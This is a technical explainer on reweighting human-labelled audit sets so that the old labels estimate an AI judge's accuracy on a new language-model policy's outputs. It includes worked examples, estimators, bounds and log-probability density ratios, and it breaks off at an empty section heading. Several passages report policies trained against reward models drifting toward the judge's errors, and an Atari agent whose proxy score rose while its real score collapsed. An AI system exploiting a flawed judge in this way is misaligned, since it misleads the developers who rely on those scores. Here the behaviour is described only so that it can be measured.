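# Estimating an AI judge's accuracy on a new policy's outputs by importance weighting

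## An AI judge's measured accuracy and the policy it was measured on

An AI judge is a model that scores a response to a prompt or picks the better of two responses. Developers of language models use AI judges to grade far more text than people could read. To measure a judge's accuracy, a developer asks people to grade some of the same items and counts how often the judge agrees with them. This agreement rate is measured on the outputs of one language model. If the developer trains that model further or replaces it, the judge will be grading a different kind of text, and the old rate may no longer hold.

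The old labels might still help estimate the judge's accuracy on the new model's outputs, through a statistical method called importance weighting. The method gives a labelled output more weight if the new model is more likely than the old one to produce it, and less weight if the new model is less likely to. The estimate is the weighted share of outputs that the judge got right.

### Policies, labels and judges

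A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and draws its answer from that distribution. Researchers call such a model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. People have labelled outputs from the old policy (π0), and the developer wants to know how accurate the judge is on outputs from the new policy (π1). The judge is the same for both policies.

Most human labels are preferences, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Some judges are general-purpose language models with written grading instructions. Others are reward models, which developers train on human preferences so that the models' scores rank responses roughly as the annotators did.

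Developers also train language models against reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects human feedback on a model's outputs, fits a reward model to the feedback, and then adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn higher rewards (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The last step is meant to change the output distribution by making high-scoring responses more probable and the rest less so. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that the reward model is trained only on the initial policy's responses, and the policy moves away from them as training continues. As a result, the score keeps rising while the quality that a human reader would see stagnates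 or falls. RLHF methods commonly include a penalty for distance from the initial policy, which limits the drift but does not prevent it.

Training on the judge's scores also tends to move the policy's outputs towards the judge's mistakes. A response that the judge overrates earns as much reward as one that deserves the same score, so training makes both more common. If the judge overrates long answers, for example, the policy will tend to write long answers, and the judge may be least reliable on those. Replacing the policy with an unrelated model doesn't push the outputs towards the judge's mistakes in particular, though the two models may still write very differently.

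### Why the human labels are the scarce part

Measuring an AI judge's accuracy requires outputs, judge verdicts and human labels, and only the human labels are expensive. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, treat this as the difference between language-model evaluation and similar older problems. In those problems nobody could run the new policy, whereas anyone with access to a new language model can generate as much text as they like. In their benchmark, a reference label from GPT-5, itself an AI model, cost 16 times as much as a judge score, and a human expert's label would presumably cost even more. Lambert makes a similar point in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. AI judges have made scoring cheap, but people still have to supply the ground truth, and leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive asset. Budgets also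 affect what people label. Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off between collecting feedback efficiently and including long conversations, so long text may well have the fewest labels.

The audit set consists of the old policy's outputs that have both a judge verdict and a human label. Judge accuracy is the share of these outputs on which the verdict agrees with the human label. The labels are noisy. Casper and colleagues cite three studies in which annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Some of a judge's apparent errors are surely cases where a second annotator would have agreed with the judge.

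An AI judge's accuracy is defined only relative to the items it is averaged over. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define a reward model's accuracy only with respect to a distribution of output pairs. They warn that a benchmark score may be misleading when the outputs of the policy being trained differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

### A worked example

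Suppose a judge agrees with the human label on 90% of short answers and on 60% of long ones. The old policy gives short answers 80% of the time. After further training, the new policy gives them only 30% of the time.

| Kind of answer | Judge accuracy | Share under old policy | Share under new policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Long | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 3.5 |

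The judge's accuracy is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.84 on the old policy's outputs and 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.69 on the new policy's outputs, although the judge and the annotators have not changed. A developer who quotes the old figure for the new policy overstates the judge's accuracy by 15 percentage points.

The developer can still use the old labels to estimate the judge's accuracy on the new policy, by weighting each item. The weight in the last column is the density ratio (also called the importance weight), which is how many times as likely an item is under the new policy as under the old one. It is 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 for short answers and 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 for long answers. An audit set of 1,000 items holds about 800 short answers, of which the judge got 720 right, and 200 long ones, of which it got 120 right. If each short answer counts as 0.375 of an item and each long answer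 as 3.5 items, the correct verdicts add up to 720 × 0.375 + 120 × 3.5 = 690, and the whole set adds up to 800 × 0.375 + 200 × 3.5 = 1,000. The weighted accuracy is therefore 0.69, which matches the judge's accuracy on the new policy.

This estimate required no new human labels. The developer only had to run the new policy and count its long answers. But the 200 long answers now account for 70% of the estimate's weight, so one unrepresentative label among them moves the result more than nine times as far as one among the short answers.

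The example is a case of covariate shift, in which the mix of texts changes while the chance of each human label, given the text, stays the same. It is also set up to favour the method, since length is the only thing that affects the judge's accuracy. Suppose instead that the new policy's long answers contain smooth-sounding mistakes that annotators catch and the judge misses, and that the old policy's long answers had few of these. Both the 60% and the 0.69 would then be too high for the new policy.

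### How much accuracy moves in practice

Gaps as large as the one in the example occur in practice. Razin and colleagues trained several reward models and tested each on the same prompts with two sets of responses, one from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and one from the small language model they were about to train. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback ranked 76.2% of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 58.7% of the small model's pairs. Another, trained only on the small model's outputs, ranked 63.0% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the small model's pairs correctly, so it was less accurate than the first on UltraFeedback but more accurate on the small model's responses.

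That experiment measured accuracy against a stronger reward model that stood in for people, so the numbers are not rates of agreement with human labels. Unfamiliar text may not explain the whole gap, because two responses from one small model may be closer in quality, and so harder to rank, than two from a mixed dataset. The cause of the gap matters less to a developer than it might seem, because the judge has to grade the pairs that the policy produces, whether they are hard or easy.

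Safety judges' accuracy also varies with the model they judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), one judge's accuracy on responses to plain harmful requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another. Ackermann and colleagues saw accuracy decline during training in a toy problem whose "responses" were points in a plane. Their reward model ranked pairs from the initial policy well, but its accuracy on pairs from the current policy dropped quickly once training had moved the policy away from where it started.

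A change of policy does not always make a judge unreliable, however. Landesberg and Narayan used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and learned on one policy's outputs how to convert judge scores into predictions of GPT-5's grades. They then applied the conversion to other policies' answers to the same prompts. It stayed correct on average for a near-copy of the first policy, for a stronger model and for a version with a different prompt. It failed for a policy built to be unhelpful, overestimating its quality by 0.31. They tested predictions of average quality, and a judge can get the average right while misgrading many individual answers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every change of policy invalidates the old measurement, and a developer needs some way to tell which changes do.

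### Where the idea comes from

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) covers models fitted to inputs from one distribution and used on inputs from another. It corrects for the difference by weighting each observation by the ratio of the two input densities, the same ratio as in the table above. The weights matter when the model is too simple to represent the true relationship, because a model that can represent it will converge on the right answer without them. A single accuracy figure is a very simple model, with one number for every kind of text, so it needs the weights unless the judge is equally accurate on every kind. Importance-weighted cross-validation later used the same weights to estimate a model's error on new data, which is closer to what a developer wants to know about a judge.

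AI safety researchers raised this problem before they proposed a statistical remedy. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wanted reward models that would be accurate in situations the agent had never visited, but wrote that they did not know what a principled solution would look like. They reproduced an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its real game score collapsed. They suggested several responses, including deferring to a human on unfamiliar inputs and collecting feedback continuously during training.

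Five years later, Casper and colleagues described the same problem in language models. They wrote that a reward model is typically inaccurate away from its training data, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go". Developers usually dealt with this by collecting fresh preference labels periodically. Doing so too often wastes labels, but if the gaps are too long, the policy can move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. They added that without labelled examples from those regions, a developer will have trouble noticing the problem. Published accounts of Llama 2 and early versions of Claude describe several rounds of RLHF, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from people.

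More recent work on judges has often not accounted for this shift. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that methods for correcting a judge's errors typically assume that the human-labelled data and the data under test come from the same distribution. The paper lets the proportion of good answers change, but it keeps the judge's error rates on good and on bad answers fixed because both datasets use the same judge and instructions. That justification fails in the worked example, where the judge and instructions also stay the same but the overall error rate rises from 16% to 31% because the answers got longer. Ackermann and colleagues do apply Shimodaira's weights to RLHF, reweighting old preference pairs to retrain the reward model for the current policy. A better policy after this retraining would not show that the same weights correctly measure a fixed judge's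 accuracy.

For that purpose, a reweighted audit set would have to serve as the labelled sample whose absence Casper and colleagues regretted. This first requires that a developer can obtain weights with tolerable variance. That is feasible when responses are classed only as short or long, because the audit set had plenty of both. It is harder when the weights apply to whole responses, because a language model seldom writes the same long text twice and the density ratio can differ enormously from one text to the next. A handful of labels may then carry almost all the weight, reducing the effective sample size of an audit set of thousands to only a few.

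Importance weighting also requires that the human label for a given text stay fixed, because weighting changes only how much each old label counts. If annotators tire of long answers after reading many of them and start to mark them down, the judge's 60% accuracy on long answers will be out of date, but the old labels will still give an estimate of 0.69, however carefully the developer weights them.

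## The reweighted accuracy estimate and what it assumes

The weights in the short-and-long example recovered the judge's accuracy on the new policy because of an identity that holds however the text is divided, even into single responses. Let t be one item the judge grades, meaning a prompt and its response or responses. Let C be 1 when the judge's verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise, so the judge's accuracy is the average of C.

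### The identity

Write P0(t) and P1(t) for the probability of item t under the old and the new policy, and c(t) for the chance that C is 1 on that item. This chance can lie between 0 and 1, since two annotators may label the same text differently. The judge's accuracy on the new policy's outputs, A, is the sum over all possible items

A = Σ P1(t) × c(t).

Multiplying and dividing each term by P0(t) changes nothing, as long as P0(t) is not zero:

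A = Σ P0(t) × [P1(t) / P0(t)] × c(t).

The bracket is the density ratio w(t), and a sum weighted by P0 is an average over the old policy's outputs. Writing E0 for that average gives

A = E0[wC].

So the accuracy on text without human labels equals a weighted average over human-labelled text. Ackermann and colleagues use the same identity with a reward model's training loss in place of C.

The derivation uses the same c(t) for both policies. If c(t) differed between them, each term would need another factor, and the old labels contain no information about that factor. Setting C to 1 everywhere also shows that E0[w] = 1, so the developer can first check that the weights average about 1 over the audit set.

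### Two estimators

The plain estimator adds up the weights of the items the judge got right and divides by the number of items, n. The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead. The two agreed in the worked example only because the weights there added up to 1,000, which was also the number of items.

| Estimator | Formula | Bias | Variance | Standard error in the example (n = 1,000) |
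|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Σ wC / n | None | (E0[w²C] − A²) / n | 3.3 points |
| Self-normalised | Σ wC / Σ w | About −E0[w²(C − A)] / n | About E0[w²(C − A)²] / n | 2.5 points |

The plain estimator is an average of independent terms, so its variance is the variance of one term divided by n. The self-normalised estimator's error, the estimate minus A, is the average of w(C − A) divided by the average weight. The numerator is zero on average and the denominator is close to 1, and treating the denominator as exactly 1 gives the variance in the table. The estimator is biased because the numerator and denominator vary together, and the bias is approximately minus their covariance. In the example the bias is 0.02 points, which is negligible beside the standard error of 2.5 points. For comparison, 1,000 fresh labels on the new policy's own outputs would give a standard error of 1.5 points.

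A slightly unlucky sample shows why the plain estimator varies more. Suppose the audit set contains 220 long answers instead of 200, and the judge is still right on 90% of short answers and 60% of long ones. The weights add up to 1,062.5. The plain estimate rises to 72.5%, while the self-normalised estimate is 68.3%, much nearer the true 69%. The plain estimate of the judge's error rate is 33.7%, so the accuracy and error estimates add up to 106%. The two self-normalised estimates always add up to 100%, and they can be computed from weights known only up to a constant factor.

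The self-normalised estimator is usually the better choice for judge accuracy. The plain estimator has lower variance only when the judge is noticeably less accurate on the most heavily weighted items than on the new policy's outputs as a whole. Both variance formulas assume independent items, an assumption that fails when the audit set has several responses per prompt. Landesberg and Narayan handle the same dependence in their confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts.

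### Weights for single responses and for pairs

What goes into w depends on what the judge grades. Let r(y) be the density ratio of a single response y, given its prompt.

| What the judge will grade | What the audit set contains | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One response | One response from the old policy | r(y) |
| A policy's response against a fixed baseline | The old policy's response against the same baseline | r(y) |
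| Two responses from the new policy | Two responses from the old policy | r(y) × r(y′) |
| The new policy's response against the old policy's | Two responses from the old policy | Average of r(y) and r(y′) |
| Any of these, on a changed mix of prompts | The same, on the old mix | The weight above × the prompt ratio |

If the baseline is fixed, its response has the same probability in both settings, so that probability cancels in the importance weight. The same holds for opponents drawn from a pool of models, provided the pool stays the same.

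Ackermann and colleagues derive the weight for a pair from the probability of a whole labelled comparison, which is the probability of the prompt, times the probability of each of the two responses, times the probability that a person prefers one over the other. In the ratio of this probability under the new policy to that under the old, the prompt term cancels because the prompts are the same, and the preference term cancels because people would label the same pair in the same way. This leaves the product of the two response ratios.

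Multiplying the weights of the two responses makes the weights of pairs more uneven. In the running example, a pair of long answers gets a weight of 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25 and a pair of short ones gets 0.14. Only about 40 of 1,000 old pairs consist of two long answers, but they account for 49% of the total weight. The product is also correct only if the developer sampled the two responses independently. A developer who generated eight responses and sent annotators the two that differed most has a different distribution of pairs and would need a different weight.

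If the prompts change as well, each item's weight is also multiplied by the ratio of its prompt's new probability to its old one. If coding questions go from 20% to 40% of the prompts, for example, the weight of every item with a coding prompt doubles, and every other weight is multiplied by 0.75. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) argue for separating prompt shift from policy shift because the two have different causes and remedies. A developer can, for instance, label more coding questions without changing the policy. They also prove that the root mean square of the combined weights is at most the root mean square of the prompt ratios times the root mean square of the response ratios on the prompt where it is largest.

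Tang and colleagues also allow the labelled data to come from a mixture of earlier policies. If an audit set pools responses from several old policies, the denominator of w can be the mixture's probability of each response. This improves the overlap, because only one of the old policies needs to write the kind of text that the new one writes.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A single accuracy figure hides which way the judge errs. For a judge that marks responses as correct or incorrect, sensitivity is the share of correct responses that it passes and specificity is the share of incorrect responses that it fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates both from unweighted counts. To get the values for the new policy, replace each count by a sum of weights:

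sensitivity = (sum of w over correct responses that the judge passed) / (sum of w over all correct responses)

specificity = (sum of w over incorrect responses that the judge failed) / (sum of w over all incorrect responses)

Each follows from applying the identity to both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the 1,000 items in the running example break down as follows.

| Answers | Weight | Correct, passed | Correct, failed | Incorrect, passed | Incorrect, failed |
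|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.375 | 570 | 30 | 50 | 150 |
| Long | 3.5 | 90 | 10 | 70 | 30 |

Without the weights, the judge's sensitivity is 660/700 = 94% and its specificity is 180/300 = 60%. With them, sensitivity falls to 92% and specificity to 38%. The drop in accuracy from 84% to 69% therefore comes almost entirely from the judge failing to catch bad long answers, which the accuracy figures alone don't show.

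The difference matters when a developer uses the two rates to correct the judge's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates the true share of correct responses as

(share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The judge would pass 79% of the new policy's answers. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate that 72% of the answers are correct, while the reweighted error rates give 57.5%, the true share in the example. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that length, style or type of prompt can make a judge's error rates differ between datasets, and it suggests estimating them separately for short and long responses. Weighting by length also corrects for the effect of length in this example.

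The correction with unweighted rates assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same under the new policy, but in the table they change. Reweighting instead assumes that the probability of each human label, given the text, stays the same, which is true in the table.

### Assumptions, and how each one breaks

**Overlap.** The old policy must be able to produce everything the new policy produces. Suppose 10% of the new policy's outputs contain calls to a search tool that the old policy didn't have, and the judge's accuracy on the other 90% is 80%. As labels are added, the self-normalised estimate will settle at 80%, while the true figure could be anywhere from 72% to 82%. The plain estimate will settle at 72%, as if the judge were wrong about every output with a search call. The average weight will be near 0.9 instead of 1, so the check mentioned above can detect the problem.

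Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models satisfy the condition formally, because the softmax function that turns a model's scores into probabilities never returns zero. But sampling settings that discard unlikely words do produce zeros, and even a probability above zero may be too small to help. If a kind of answer makes up one in 10,000 of the old policy's outputs and 20% of the new policy's, its weight is 2,000. An audit set of 1,000 items will contain no such answer about 90% of the time, and the estimate will then leave out a fifth of what the judge has to grade. Tang and colleagues, like Landesberg and Narayan, therefore also require the average squared weight to be finite, though it can still be very large.

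**The judge and its prompt stay fixed.** This assumption fails when a provider updates the model without changing its name, or when a developer rewords the grading instructions between the audit and the new evaluation. It also fails whenever a model that grades its own answers is updated, because the update changes both the policy and the judge. Of the five assumptions, this is the easiest to repair. The human labels don't depend on the judge, so the developer can run the current judge on the old outputs, recompute C and apply the same weights.

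The reweighted estimate measures how often the judge would agree with the original raters, following their original instructions, on the new policy's outputs. Suppose those raters were crowdworkers, and the developer now wants to know how well the judge agrees with specialists who follow a stricter guideline. If the specialists would reverse 10% of the old labels, regardless of whether the judge had agreed with them, an accuracy of 80% would fall to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% even if the policy stayed the same. No weighting of the old labels can reveal this drop, so the developer has to decide whether the original raters' labels are still the right standard.

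The estimate assumes that items are chosen for labelling at random, but developers often ask people to label the items on which the judge seemed unsure. Suppose a judge is unsure about 600 of 2,000 outputs and is right on 65% of those and 95% of the other 1,400. Its overall accuracy is 86%, but a developer who labels all 600 unsure items and a random tenth of the rest will find that the judge agrees with only about 71% of the labels. Because the developer knows each item's probability of being labelled, they can correct for this by also dividing each label's weight by that probability. Landesberg and Narayan make the same adjustment for uneven labelling in their estimates of average quality. The correction isn't available when annotators skip answers they find confusing, or when someone deletes the comparisons that annotators couldn't decide, unless the developer keeps a record of the missing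 items.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends choosing how many correct and how many incorrect responses to label, because a well-chosen split gives shorter confidence intervals. Weighted sensitivity and specificity remain valid under such a split, because each is an average within one kind of label. Overall accuracy is valid only if the developer first restores the two kinds to their natural proportions. Landesberg and Narayan show how large the error from selecting by label can be, though for estimates of the preference rate rather than judge accuracy. People preferred the first response in about 51% of their test pairs. Their own estimate was 0.14 too low when they built calibration sets with a share of 30%, and 0.14 too high with a share of 70%, while an estimate based on sensitivity and specificity stayed within 0.007 on average.

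**The estimate assumes that each human label has the same chance, given the full text, in the labeled data and on the new policy's outputs.** This assumption let the preference term cancel in the weight for pairs. It can fail even with the same raters and instructions. If the prompt asks who holds a public office, an election can change the right label for an answer whose wording stays the same. A shift in what annotators prefer also breaks the assumption, on a larger scale.

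This assumption is most plausible when the weights are based on the full text of each answer. Weights based on length alone break it when the new policy's long answers contain many smooth-sounding mistakes and the old policy's do not, as in the earlier variant of the example. Full-text weights avoid this problem because they rise for answers that contain such mistakes. However, these weights also vary the most, and the developer still needs old answers that contain such mistakes.

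### How far accuracy could move

Even without computing a weighted estimate, the size of the shift limits how much the judge's accuracy can change. Let α be the accuracy on the old policy's outputs. The weights average 1 and C averages α, so the change in accuracy is the covariance of the two under the old policy:

A − α = E0[(w − 1)(C − α)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of w under the old policy is the chi-square divergence, χ². The variance of C is α(1 − α), since C is either 0 or 1. Hence

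|A − α| ≤ √χ² × √(α(1 − α)).

With α = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the limit is 1 × √0.16 = 0.4. The judge's accuracy on the new policy could be as low as 40% or as high as 100%, since adding 0.4 to 0.8 would exceed the maximum possible accuracy.

A simple shift can bring accuracy down to the low end. Suppose the new policy is half as likely as the old one to produce each item the judge gets right, and three times as likely to produce each item the judge gets wrong. The weights are then 0.5 and 3, their variance is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1, and the new accuracy is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Training a policy on the judge's scores can shift its outputs in this direction.

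Most shifts lower accuracy by less than the bound allows. In the running example χ² is 1.56 and α is 0.84, so the bound permits a fall of 46 points, but the actual fall is 15. The bound is loose here because it assumes that the shift could make any of the disagreements more common. Length accounts for only part of the disagreement, and the rest is random within the short and the long answers. Replacing the standard deviation of C with that of c(t), the judge's accuracy on each kind of item, gives a tighter bound. In the example c(t) is 0.9 or 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the bound becomes 1.25 × 0.12 = 15 points, the same as the actual fall. However, a developer seldom knows c(t) for every kind of text and has to use the looser bound.

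The looser version gives a useful guarantee only for very small shifts. It guarantees a change of at most 5 points from an accuracy of 80% only if χ² is below 0.016. Once χ² reaches 4, the bound allows an accuracy of zero. In the running example, χ² is about 5.6 for pairs in which both answers come from the policy.

Tang and colleagues prove a similar result for reward models. When rewards range from 0 to 1, the average reward that a model assigns to the new policy's outputs differs from the average true reward by at most √(1 + χ²) times the model's root mean squared error on its training distribution. With an error of 0.1 and χ² = 1, the average reward could be wrong by up to 0.14. The result limits the error in average reward, not in judge accuracy. For example, a reward model that scores every response 0.1 too high has an error of 0.1 but still ranks every pair correctly.

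The factor in Tang and colleagues' bound contains 1 + χ² where the accuracy bound has χ², because their lemma limits the whole error under the new policy and not just its change. The same argument applied to the judge's mistakes would give a minimum accuracy of 37% in the case above, slightly weaker than the accuracy bound's 40%. The accuracy bound benefits from starting at a known value, α, which the audit set supplies directly, whereas preference labels don't normally reveal the squared error that Tang and colleagues' bound needs.

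Both bounds also require χ², which a developer usually has to estimate from the same weights used to estimate the accuracy. If a few very rare items carry the largest weights, most audit sets will contain none of them, and the estimated χ² will be too low precisely when the shift is most dangerous.

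## Density ratios from the policies' own log-probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In principle, a developer who can run both policies can therefore compute the density ratio of any response in the audit set instead of estimating it. But the ratio for a long response is a product of hundreds or thousands of factors, so errors too small to notice in any one factor can compound and make the weight badly wrong.

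### Scoring a response with both policies

To score an existing response, the developer runs the model over the text and reads off, at each position, the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. This is teacher forcing. The full procedure for one response is:

1. Run the old policy over the prompt and the response, and record the log-probability of each response token.
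2. Do the same with the new policy.
3. Subtract the old log-probability from the new one at each token, and add up the differences.
4. Exponentiate the sum.

In symbols, for a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

r(y) = exp( Σₜ [log π1(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − log π0(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)] ),

where y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before position t. Suppose a response has four tokens, with log-probabilities of −0.2, −1.6, −0.5 and −0.1 under the old policy and −0.3, −0.9, −0.4 and −0.1 under the new one. The sums are −2.4 and −1.7, so the weight is e^0.7, or about 2. For a pair of responses, the developer adds the two responses' sums before exponentiating, which multiplies their ratios. It is best to stay in logarithms until the last step, because the probability of a 1,000-token response is often smaller than the smallest number that a computer's standard format can hold.

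The sum covers only the tokens that the policy generated. In a longer conversation, the user's later messages and the results from a search tool cancel as the prompt does, provided that the user and the tool would react to the same text in the same way whichever policy wrote it. The sum includes the token that ends the response, since its probability helps determine how long the answers are. A response cut off by a length limit has no such token, but its weight is still correct if both policies have the same limit.

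### Matching the conditions under which the text was sampled

The denominator has to be the old policy's probability of generating the response when it was sampled, and the numerator has to be the new policy's probability of generating it in use. Both probabilities depend on the sampling settings as well as the model.

One of these settings is the temperature, a number by which the engine divides the model's raw scores before it turns them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. For example, if only two tokens are possible, and at temperature 1 the old policy gives the second one a probability of 0.2 and the new policy gives it 0.4, the ratio is 2. At temperature 0.7 the probabilities become 0.12 and 0.36, and the ratio is about 3. A developer who samples at 0.7 but scores at 1 underestimates this factor by a third, and a long response has many such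 factors. At temperature 0 the method fails, because each policy then has only one possible response to each prompt. The weight is zero for every old response that the new policy wouldn't reproduce word for word.

Many systems also truncate the distribution before they sample. *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding* (2025) describes the two common schemes. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If the new policy's truncation excludes a token that appears in an old response, the new policy could not have written that response, and the correct weight is zero. This can leave most of an audit set with zero weight. If the old policy sampled without truncation and 1% of its tokens fall outside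 the new policy's top-p set, a 500-token response has only a 0.7% chance of having a nonzero weight, even if the two policies are otherwise identical.

Truncation can also make the ratio undefined. Because of rounding differences, a token may be just inside the top-p set when the old policy samples it but just outside when the developer scores the text later. The denominator is then zero for a response that the old policy wrote. Ignoring the truncation avoids the division by zero but gives the wrong probabilities, because it leaves out the rescaling, which can raise each token's log-probability by up to 0.05 when p is 0.95.

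The system prompt is part of the policy, so each policy needs its own system prompt when the developer scores a response, even if the two policies share the same weights. Each also needs its own chat template, the markers that show the model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. With the wrong template, the model scores the response as a continuation of text unlike its training data.

Tokenisation causes a less visible mismatch, because a model can often produce the same text from different sequences of tokens. If the developer saves only the text and retokenises it later, the tokens may differ from those the policy sampled. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, recommend passing on the token IDs. That doesn't help when the two policies have different tokenisers. The developer can still compare the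 text's total log-probability under each policy, but each total usually covers only one of the token sequences that could produce the text.

Li and colleagues also list sources of mismatch in what the sampling software reports. Some engines return log-probabilities from before temperature and truncation are applied, and others return them from after. They recommend having the sampler report the distribution it drew from. The simplest safeguard for an audit set is therefore to save the token IDs and the log-probabilities from that distribution when the old policy writes the responses.

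A policy's log-probabilities don't account for what happens after sampling, such as a product showing only the best of several responses or a safety filter replacing some responses with a refusal.

### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write a stretch of reasoning before they answer, and users and annotators usually see only the answer. Let z be the reasoning and y the answer. The probability of the answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it,

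π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) × π(y | x, z).

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because there are far too many possible lines of reasoning. What the developer can compute is the ratio for the reasoning and the answer together:

r(z, y) = [π1(z | x) × π1(y | x, z)] / [π0(z | x) × π0(y | x, z)].

This joint ratio is a valid weight for anything that depends only on the answer, because its average over the reasoning with which the old policy reaches a given answer is the answer's own ratio, r(y). The weighted average of C is therefore the same in expectation with either ratio, as long as neither the judge nor the annotators read the reasoning. If the judge reads it, the reasoning is part of the item and the joint ratio is the natural weight.

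The joint ratio costs precision, however, because its variance under the old policy is

Var0[r(z, y)] = Var0[r(y)] + E0[ Var0( r(z, y) | y ) ].

The second term is the variation among lines of reasoning that end in the same answer, which has no bearing on judge accuracy. Suppose the old policy reasons briefly 80% of the time and at length 20% of the time, the new policy does the reverse, and the answers don't depend on the length of the reasoning. Every answer's own ratio is 1, so the old labels need no weighting. But the joint ratios are 0.25 and 4, which reduces the effective sample size to 31% of the audit set. In practice the loss may be much larger, since the reasoning is often many times longer than the answer.

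Two plausible shortcuts give wrong weights. The first is to score the answer without the reasoning, which measures how likely the model is to give that answer without thinking, even though the policy in use does think. The second is to keep the old policy's reasoning and compare only the probabilities of the answer that follows it. The resulting estimate applies to a hybrid that reasons like the old policy and answers like the new one.

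When answers are very short, the developer can estimate r(y) by sampling. For a multiple-choice question, the developer can have each policy answer a thousand times, then estimate the ratio for each option from the shares of the two policies' answers that chose it. Long answers almost never recur, so counting does not work for them. The developer also cannot compute the joint ratio if a provider withholds the reasoning or returns only a summary of it.

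### Audit sets pooled from several old policies

When an audit set pools responses from several rounds of training, the denominator is the mixture's probability of each response. If policy k wrote a share λₖ of the responses, the weight is

w(y) = π1(y | x) / Σₖ λₖ πₖ(y | x).

The developer has to compute each response's probability under every old policy, not just the one that generated it. Dividing by the probability under the generating policy alone also gives an unbiased estimate, but it wastes information.

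In the running example, the new policy gives long answers 70% of the time. If half of the audit set comes from policy A, which gives long answers 20% of the time, and half from policy B, which gives them 60% of the time, then 40% of the pooled answers are long. The mixture weights are therefore 0.70/0.40 = 1.75 for long answers and 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 for short ones, and the effective sample size is 73% of the audit set. Weights based only on the policy that generated each response range from 0.375 to 3.5 and reduce the effective sample size to 55%.

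Using the mixture as the denominator can greatly reduce the weights of whole responses. Suppose policy A wrote a response with a log-probability of −320, while policy B gives it −302 and the new policy −300. Relative to A alone, the weight is e^20, or nearly 500 million. Relative to an equal mixture of A and B, it is about 15, because B's probability for the response is much closer to the new policy's. If an old policy contributed a share λ of the audit set, no mixture weight can exceed 1/λ times the weight relative to that policy. A late checkpoint close to the new policy is therefore valuable even if it supplied only a tenth of the labeled responses.

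The shares must be correct for each prompt. If policy A answered only coding questions, its share is zero on every other prompt. If a developer can no longer run one of the old policies, dropping only its term from the sum would make the denominator too small. The developer must also drop that policy's responses and recompute the shares.

### How errors per token add up

Errors in the log-probabilities add up over the response before the developer exponentiates, so they distort the density ratio more when they have the same sign than when they partly cancel. The table gives two cases in nats, the unit of natural logarithms.

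| Response length in tokens | Effect on the weight of a systematic error of 0.001 nats a token | Effective sample left by independent errors of 0.02 nats a token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | × 1.1 | 96% |
| 1,000 | × 2.7 | 67% |
| 10,000 | × 22,000 | 2% |

A systematic error of 0.001 nats per token, or about 0.1% of each token's probability, adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens and changes the response's weight by a factor of e, about 2.7. This factor would cancel in the self-normalised estimate if all responses had the same length, but lengths differ. Suppose the short answers in the running example have 100 tokens and the long ones 1,000. An error of +0.001 nats per token then multiplies the long answers' weights by 2.7 and the short answers' weights by only 1.1, which lowers the estimate of judge accuracy from 69% to 64%. An error of −0.001 nats per token raises it to 75%.

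Independent errors partly cancel. Over 1,000 tokens, per-token errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats produce a total error with a standard deviation of 0.02 × √1,000 = 0.63 nats and a variance s² of 0.4. If the total error is roughly normal, it multiplies the effective sample size by e^(−s²), or about 0.67. This reduction is in addition to the one caused by variation in the true weights.

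Independent errors can also bias the estimate slightly. Exponentiating a symmetric error multiplies the average weight by e^(s²/2), an increase of 22% for the 1,000-token answers and 2% for the 100-token ones. In the running example, this lowers the estimate by about 1 point.

### Disagreement between engines

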